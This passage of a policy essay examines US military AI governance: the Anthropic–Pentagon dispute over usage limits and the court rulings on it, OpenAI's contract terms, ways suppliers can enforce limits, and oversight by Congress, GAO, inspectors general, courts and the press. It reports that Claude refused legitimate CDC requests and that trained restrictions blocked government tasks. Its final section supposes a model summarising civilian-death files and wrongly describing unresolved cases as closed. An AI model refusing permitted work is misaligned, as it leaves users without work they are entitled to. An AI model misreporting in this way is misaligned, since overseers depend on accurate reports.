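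Two former officials writing for the Council on Foreign Relations were more sympathetic to the memorandum than its rhetoric might suggest. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, denied that it was deregulation and thought it required both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for review under Directive 3000.09, saw "more continuity than change", because Biden's memorandum had also relied on a human chain of command. But Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out its own policy, and Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

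Critics put less weight on the stated principles. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

Horowitz is right about the principles, but the procedures changed a great deal. The framework set out what agencies had to do before using a risky system and required them to record exceptions. NSPM-11 sets general goals and leaves the procedures to later documents. The need for speed does not fully justify this, since the framework already let a chief AI officer waive a test that would have delayed a critical operation. The waiver required a written explanation, which investigators would later want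 to read.

The administration's position on suppliers is stronger. When Central Command went to war, its targeting platform had Claude built in, and the Pentagon was in dispute with the company that made Claude. That would worry any military. Having several suppliers reduces the risk, but it also means more models to test.

Although the chain of command is a good way to determine who is responsible for a strike, it is unreliable for detecting failures because the commander who must answer for them also controls much of the evidence, as Central Command did after Minab.

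## Should the company that makes the model be able to limit its use?

The company that supplies a military model can also limit its use. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use Claude for any legal purpose, even one the usage policy prohibited. The dispute reached two federal courts, which came to opposite conclusions.

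### From contract to ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of which is undisputed. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave it a top secret facility clearance. Its July 2025 agreement was to run for two years. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it had always contained the two limits.

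In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's models were not reliable enough to run them, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection to mass surveillance was about values and gaps in the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

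On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told the California court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael's account, as the court relates it, does not name the operation, but press reports linked the conversation to the Maduro raid. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

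On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

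The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company. American forces attacked Iran the following day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it applied to customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

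### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

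On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation broke the 2010-era statute, partly because Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the ruling, the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could sabotage a running model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies.

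The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

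The two courts disagreed partly because they were reading different statutes. One refers to an "adversary", which suggests an enemy, and the other to "any person". The majority also read "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion as holding that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court.

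Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, concluded that Congress had meant the 2018 act for "nefarious actors" who use deception. Henderson wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. This is the weakest point in the majority's reading, because a licence term that both sides have seen and signed is close to the opposite of sabotage, and the department can refuse to sign it.

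Both courts applied the First Amendment to the same events, so the statutes cannot explain their disagreement over free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which the majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had called them a security risk until the argument became public.

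Timing alone cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism. Two other pieces of evidence support Lin's view. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also told the California court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. That fear is hard to reconcile with the view that the only problem was a missing contract term. Henderson did not rule on the free speech question.

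On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind conflict with the dictionary definitions the majority used. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

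For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published parts of the text on 28 February. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

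The contract language is weaker than the red lines. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not human control of each shot, and allows autonomous weapons that pass its senior review. If no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the system from directing it. The original surveillance clause had a similar fault, because it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities.

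After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. It forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had singled out. According to OpenAI, the department also gave an assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment goes further than the law as Amodei described it, but it applies only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that an analyst collects while investigating a foreigner.

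| Limit | Existing American rule | What the limit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Allowed after senior review, with some exemptions | A ban |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | The same requirement | Nothing beyond a contractual promise |
| OpenAI: realistic testing under the 2023 directive | The same directive | Possible protection if the directive changes |
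| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Agencies may buy some bulk data without a warrant | A ban |
| OpenAI, February: no "unconstrained monitoring" | The same legal authorities | Very little |
| OpenAI, March: no deliberate monitoring, including with purchased data | Agencies may buy some bulk data without a warrant | A ban on intentional use |
| OpenAI: cloud deployment only | None | A technical restriction |

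A limit that restates the law still has some value. Only the government can enforce the law itself, but the supplier can end the contract if the government breaks the limit. The limit doesn't protect against a bad law, or against a department that interprets the law in its own favor. The Pentagon's manual, for example, changed its position on whether attackers must presume that people and buildings are civilian. The department can therefore come to consider a use lawful because its lawyers have changed their interpretation.

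OpenAI believes the contract guards against this by fixing the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point to the words "consistent with applicable law", which would normally mean the law in force at the time of use. OpenAI's argument is most plausible for the testing requirement, because it cites the directive by date (25 January 2023). The human-control clause has no date, so what it requires would probably change with department policy.

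The sentence on testing may matter more than OpenAI's red lines. It covers AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", and under the directive, some software that ranks targets is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. OpenAI could argue that a targeting assistant built on its model must pass realistic tests before it is used. The department could reply that an assistant is not a weapon system, the same argument that keeps Maven out of the directive's review.

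The other suppliers' terms are harder to compare. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hegseth's January strategy made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory, so the companies that joined the classified networks in May presumably accepted some version of it.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

Anthropic enforced its two limits by contract and had no technical means of enforcing them. A supplier can sue or end the agreement after a breach, but only if it finds out. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, so it would depend on a leak, a partner's disclosure or the department's own honesty. Asking about use is also risky, since one executive's question to a vendor ended up in the memo that called Anthropic a security threat.

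*The company can train the model to refuse some requests.* These refusals work even when nobody at the company is watching. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and it also trains the model on a "constitution" of general principles. Refusals work well for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, but poorly for Anthropic's two limits, because the model has to judge each request on its own. A request to summarise a person's travel records looks the same whether the person is the only suspect or one of ten million people. A model that labels a vehicle as hostile may have no information about whether a human will check the label before a missile launches.

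Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. The California court described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit under fire cannot wait for a fix.

A company could limit its model's use through staff with security clearances. OpenAI places its own engineers with the government and has cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could notice a pattern that no single request reveals. OpenAI doesn't explain whether they review individual uses or only help run the system, and that makes a large difference. Secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public, or most of their colleagues, what they had seen, so their influence would come mainly from objecting internally and advising OpenAI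 on whether to continue the work.

A supplier can limit use by withdrawing service, which it can do quickly if it runs the model in its own cloud. Anthropic cannot cut off the Pentagon this way because it has no access to its deployed models, but it can decline to supply the next version. That is a real penalty for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release, but it does not stop an operation already under way.

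Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires that no supplier be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval, which rules out the fastest form of withdrawal. It does not appear to stop a supplier from letting a contract expire. Its effect on OpenAI is less clear, because the company had announced three months earlier that it would keep full discretion over its safety software and update the classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. A classifier that only raises an alarm seems compatible with the memorandum, but one that blocks an answer arguably disables part of the system.

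Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal message that The Information published. That is too harsh if the layer works as OpenAI describes it. A contract that combined Anthropic's stricter wording with the better means of detecting a breach that OpenAI negotiated would be stronger than either company's.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

A supplier has withdrawn service from a military customer at least once. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage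 and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

Microsoft relied on its own business records, including evidence of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and did not read the ministry's files. So a cloud host can sometimes confirm a breach of its terms without seeing any content, which a model maker cannot do if it supplies a copy of the model and has no further involvement.

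The case is less encouraging about whether a company can detect misuse and stop it. Microsoft acted after journalists exposed the project, and a review published in May had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Azure within days of the August article, apparently intending to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's withdrawal probably didn't end the surveillance. The company also kept other Israeli government business, including cybersecurity work.

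Microsoft acted against a foreign customer with little power to retaliate, whereas Anthropic defied its own government, which threatened to compel its services and then tried to cut it off from every military contractor in the country. Few suppliers could withstand that, and fewer will defy their government after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### The case for leaving it to the government

If suppliers decide which lawful operations their products may support, a few executives gain power over national defence without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss the head of Anthropic. The executives' views may also change. People who welcome a limit on surveillance might object if another company's owner ruled out helping an ally the owner disliked.

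The practical objection is that a limit could cause a model to fail troops in combat. The D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted by Reuters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, and filed a brief on the government's side.

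Michael gave the most troubling example. According to his declaration, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because nobody should have to wait for a company to answer the phone while missiles are approaching. A flat ban announced in advance would be safer. Commanders could plan around it and keep another system ready, so troops would not discover the limit in the middle of a fight.

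Company limits become harder to follow as the number of suppliers grows. If eight companies each had their own rules, an officer using Maven would need to know which model was running and what its maker allowed, and an integrator could change those limits overnight by swapping models. One set of public rules for every supplier would be much easier to follow.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to insist on its own terms when it buys a model, but they do not justify punishing a company that declines to sell on those terms. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei also accepted that the department had the right to choose its contractors, so the two sides agreed on who decides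 what the Pentagon buys.

### The case for letting suppliers set limits

An "any lawful use" clause relies on the law to forbid whatever should be forbidden. Amodei's example of purchased data shows why the law may not do so. When it took hundreds of analysts to combine scattered records into a profile of one person, the expense protected most people, and Congress had less reason to legislate. A model removes that expense long before Congress changes the law.

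Democratic control is also weaker here than the government implies. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" clause by memo, without a vote in Congress, and the department's own lawyers usually decide in secret what counts as lawful. Citizens cannot object to a classified use that never becomes public. A supplier's refusal may be one of the few signals that reach the public, as Amodei's statement did in February, but it reveals only what the government wants permission to do. A supplier that cannot see how the department uses its model is no better placed than a newspaper to report a breach.

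Makers also know things about their models that customers don't. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's capabilities and "failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise. Engineers routinely set limits of this kind, such as a 40-tonne maximum load for a bridge, without claiming authority over how the army uses its tanks.

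The comparison works for autonomous weapons because the objection to them is mostly about reliability, and tests could eventually answer it. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, and Amodei wrote that the department had not accepted. A better contract would have specified the tests a model had to pass and lifted the limit once it passed them. For surveillance, the comparison fails because a more accurate model could make the harm worse. Congress should decide whether the state compiles a profile of every citizen. Until it does, a company has good reason to decline to build the tool, but it should not expect its refusal to decide the question.

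An "any lawful use" clause also affects who is liable when a model causes harm. A supplier's limit on use can serve as the warning that the government contractor defence requires. If the Pentagon strikes out that limit and uses the model anyway, it becomes harder to hold the supplier liable.

A single company's refusal has limited effect while others are willing to sell. Within about two months of designating Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Suppliers could agree to impose the same limit, but an agreement among competitors on the terms they offer a customer may violate antitrust law. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the limit into a statute.

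Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the school at Minab, because Claude was not running an autonomous weapon there and the people in the school were not Americans under surveillance. Amodei wrote two days before the strike that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and the company's policy allowed the kind of target analysis that CENTCOM used Maven for. For targeting, a supplier could do more good by attaching conditions to permitted uses. It could require dated sources in every summary, a full record of each nomination and a test of each new configuration. The department might object that even these conditions restrict lawful use, but none would let a company stop a strike, and two of them would leave evidence for investigators.

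## Who outside the chain of command can check a classified system?

A complete record of a nomination is of little use to the public if only the command that made the nomination may read it. Central Command was able to hold on to the Minab report, which concerned its own decisions. Congressional committees, GAO and inspectors general generally have a right to see classified files, but none of them can discipline an officer. Judges can sometimes order the government to produce evidence. Whistleblowers and reporters can reveal facts that nobody has agreed to release.

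### Committees of Congress

Members of Congress are entitled to see classified material because of their office, so they do not need security clearances. In practice, most of the classified material Congress receives goes to the armed services, intelligence and defence appropriations committees, whose staff do need clearances. These committees can question officials in closed session, subpoena documents and withhold funding.

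A subpoena normally needs the support of the majority party, so the Democratic senators who wrote to the Pentagon about Minab in July could not compel an answer. Enforcing a subpoena against a resistant administration can also take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. Withholding funds tends to work faster. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could similarly withhold funds until the Pentagon hands over the Minab report.

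Committees also have to know what to ask for, and they rely heavily on the department to tell them. That is harder when relations are poor, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Regular reports help because committees receive them without first having to suspect a problem. A 2017 law already requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations. Congress could require those reports to state whether software had proposed or ranked the target, which would also force the department to start recording it.

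### GAO's reviews of 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, has staff with security clearances and has a legal right to federal agencies' records. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless they concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It cannot order anyone to act on its findings.

GAO still has far better access than the public. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO auditors consulted a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities and picked four purchases to study in depth. They found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. The department agreed to start doing so.

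The October 2026 review examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set six "tenets" for the programme, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO reported that by February 2026 officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and thought the true number was probably higher (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

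Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the department's five armed services, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and two intelligence agencies, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

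| Survey question | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Did any requirement for the project match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's output once it is in use? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance establish an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had taken steps |
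| Does guidance establish oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven had taken steps |

In procurement, a requirement is something a system must do before the department accepts it. The four projects without a matching requirement may still have been well tested, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But unless a tenet becomes a requirement, testers have no standard to check it against, and a supplier can't fail for not meeting it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction.

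Two of the written answers are directly relevant to language models in classified systems. A Marine Corps respondent wrote that tools for Responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, where targeting takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that the data, algorithms and characteristics of companies' proprietary models were not transparent.

The department was also short of central staff. The division that runs Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four of the ten components said they had problems in that period that the council could have helped with. By April 2026 the department had not completed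 29 of the 64 lines of effort it had set itself in 2022.

### What ten cases can show

GAO did not choose the ten cases at random and warned against generalising from them, so four out of ten is not a reliable estimate of the share of all 378 systems that ignore the tenets. Even in a random sample of ten, a result of four would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

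Respondents were describing their own projects and had some reason to make them look good, so their unfavourable answers are more credible than their favourable ones. An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system may be the wrong person to ask, but it would still be a problem if nobody had been assigned to monitor it.

The survey's ten cases are enough to disprove a general claim. If the Pentagon told Congress that all its AI projects had requirements based on the tenets, four of the survey's answers would refute it. The survey also found problems worth looking for elsewhere, such as the missing tools on classified networks. It cannot show how Central Command used Maven in Iran, because that command was not among the ten and the survey ended six months before the war.

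GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it must meet. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication.

The department has acted on only some of GAO's earlier advice. After a 2022 recommendation, it issued a new AI strategy and a process for reviewing it every year. A recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce was still open in September 2025, and the department had told GAO that some of the work would need extra money. GAO cannot order the department to act, so in October it asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce.

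### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The office can see classified records and subpoena documents from contractors, so it could in principle obtain Central Command's records and Palantir's logs. It is probably the overseer best placed to reconstruct a single strike.

The secretary of defense can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect operational plans, intelligence or other matters of national security, but must explain this to Congress within 30 days. The president can also dismiss an inspector general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The office can still publicly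 criticise a secretary, as it did in a December 2025 report that faulted Hegseth for sending details of planned strikes in Yemen over the messaging app Signal, although he had declined an interview.

The DoD OIG's work on AI has so far dealt with management. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, which covers how that office governs and buys AI, appeared in redacted form in November 2024. The AI office was late with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, which left other staff unsure what it was responsible for. The evaluation lists one of its two recommendations as "closed", which means that inspectors have verified the work, and the other as "resolved", which means only that managers have agreed to act or proposed a remedy.

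### State secrets and political questions

A lawsuit can force the government to answer under oath, but two doctrines often end cases about military operations before that happens.

Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of court if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge decides whether such a danger exists, sometimes without looking at the evidence. If it does, the judge excludes the evidence, even if it would have won the case. The case may continue without it, but a court can dismiss the whole suit if the plaintiffs cannot prove their claim without the evidence or, in several appeals courts, if excluding it deprives the defendant of a valid defence.

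The state secrets privilege rests on *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force's original claim was not fraudulent, because even mundane details might have seemed sensitive at the time.

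In the invented case of the textile workshop, the families' claim against the integrator would depend on the standing instructions and the search log, and the integrator's defence would depend on what the Pentagon had specified. If the government invoked the state secrets privilege over all of this, neither side could prove its case, and the judge would probably dismiss the claim.

The political question doctrine keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the full D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit because deciding it would have required judging whether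 the president was right to attack. The dispute over Minab is also about what American intelligence believed a building was.

The same court relied on that decision in *Jaber v. United States* (2017), a case about a drone strike in Yemen that killed a policeman and a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal but objected to leaving the matter to the other branches, writing that "congressional oversight is a joke".

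Contractors can invoke the doctrine too, even after *Hencely*, because it is separate from the combat exception that the Supreme Court refused to extend to them in that case. Plaintiffs would do well to base their case on what the software left out rather than on the decision to strike.

Courts can handle classified evidence. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge examine it in private and approve unclassified summaries. If a summary is not good enough for a fair trial, the judge can dismiss the charge. Secrecy can therefore hurt the government's case, whereas in civil suits under *Reynolds* it usually hurts the plaintiffs' case. Congress could write similar rules for civil cases and has considered doing so.

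### Whistleblowers and the press

A member of the armed forces may report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and federal law prohibits reprisals. Intelligence staff and contractors have a narrower route. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass the complaint to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible.

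The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst's report that a summary obscured the age of a file would probably qualify, but a report that 30 seconds was too little time to review a target might be treated as a policy disagreement.

Divided work is another obstacle because each person sees only a part that looks harmless. The analyst sees a summary without a date but not the instruction that removed the date. The integrator's engineer knows about the instruction but may never learn which strikes it affected.

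None of these laws protects someone who gives classified documents to a reporter, and American law has no public-interest defence for such leaks. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked papers about the drone campaign, including one showing that nearly nine in ten people killed during a five-month operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

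Even so, the press has produced most of what is publicly known about Minab. Reporters can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how *The New York Times* obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths for an analysis it published in 2021. Such requests work only if the department has written something down. Anonymous accounts are harder to rely on. Bloomberg's and CNN's versions of the Minab warnings conflict, and a reporter cannot demand the log that would show which is right. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on gathering information.

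### The defence bill for 2027

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, which makes it the most likely vehicle for new rules on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association describes a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment", and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force"
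- give operators enough data to supervise a system, a way to intervene or shut it down, and manual control if it fails
- require records of the data and logic used to select targets
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so the secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. It would have the Pentagon's testing office check these systems in realistic conditions, in a year when the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it largely accepted lethal autonomous weapons.

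The requirement for records would help an outside investigator most. Its value for Maven depends on which systems the final wording covers. If lawmakers adopt the directive's definitions, a targeting assistant could again be left out. The word "logic" also needs a careful definition. For a ranking formula it might mean the formula itself, but for a language model the useful equivalents are the request, the instructions and the documents supplied.

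The committee's text mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. It also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own proposals. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

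Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further than the committee's text on nuclear weapons by banning the use of AI to choose their targets. Under the committee's text, a person would have to decide to launch, but software could still have chosen what the missile would hit. The argument about conventional strikes involves the same distinction. The July House bill's rule about checking targets against a non-AI source concerns the evidence in front of the person approving a strike, whereas the committee's rules mostly concern the design of the system, and an effective law would need both kinds.

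In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). As of 9 December there was no final law. The House and Senate had each released a text on 8 December, and *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported that they had failed to agree on a compromise. *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (The Defense Post, 2026) presents the House version as the agreed compromise. That appears to be wrong, because the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its own text as the "negotiated" one, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) also describes the two texts as different.

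The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections that bear on oversight. They cover deputy directors for the testing office, the availability of the office's annual reports, and a repository for test data. The Senate committee's AI rules do not bind anyone until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

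The next Congress first meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The new committee majorities will also determine who can issue subpoenas, which may affect an existing case such as Minab sooner than a new statute would.

### AI in the paperwork of oversight

Congress requires hundreds of reports a year from the Pentagon, and many arrive late. Language models are good at drafting this kind of document, and Pentagon staff already have chatbots on GenAI.mil. Faster drafting could help a committee that would otherwise wait a year for a report.

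Overseers would then depend on the same kind of summary as the officers they oversee. If a model condensed 400 files on reported civilian deaths into a ten-page report and described three unresolved cases as closed, the committee would have no reason to ask about them. It is a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully in a legally required report to Congress, but an official who signed the model's draft in good faith would not have lied.

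Congress could prevent this without banning AI drafting. It could require the department to disclose when a model wrote a substantial part of a report, name an official who has checked each figure, and keep the source files ready for committee staff. Staff could then check a few entries against those files.

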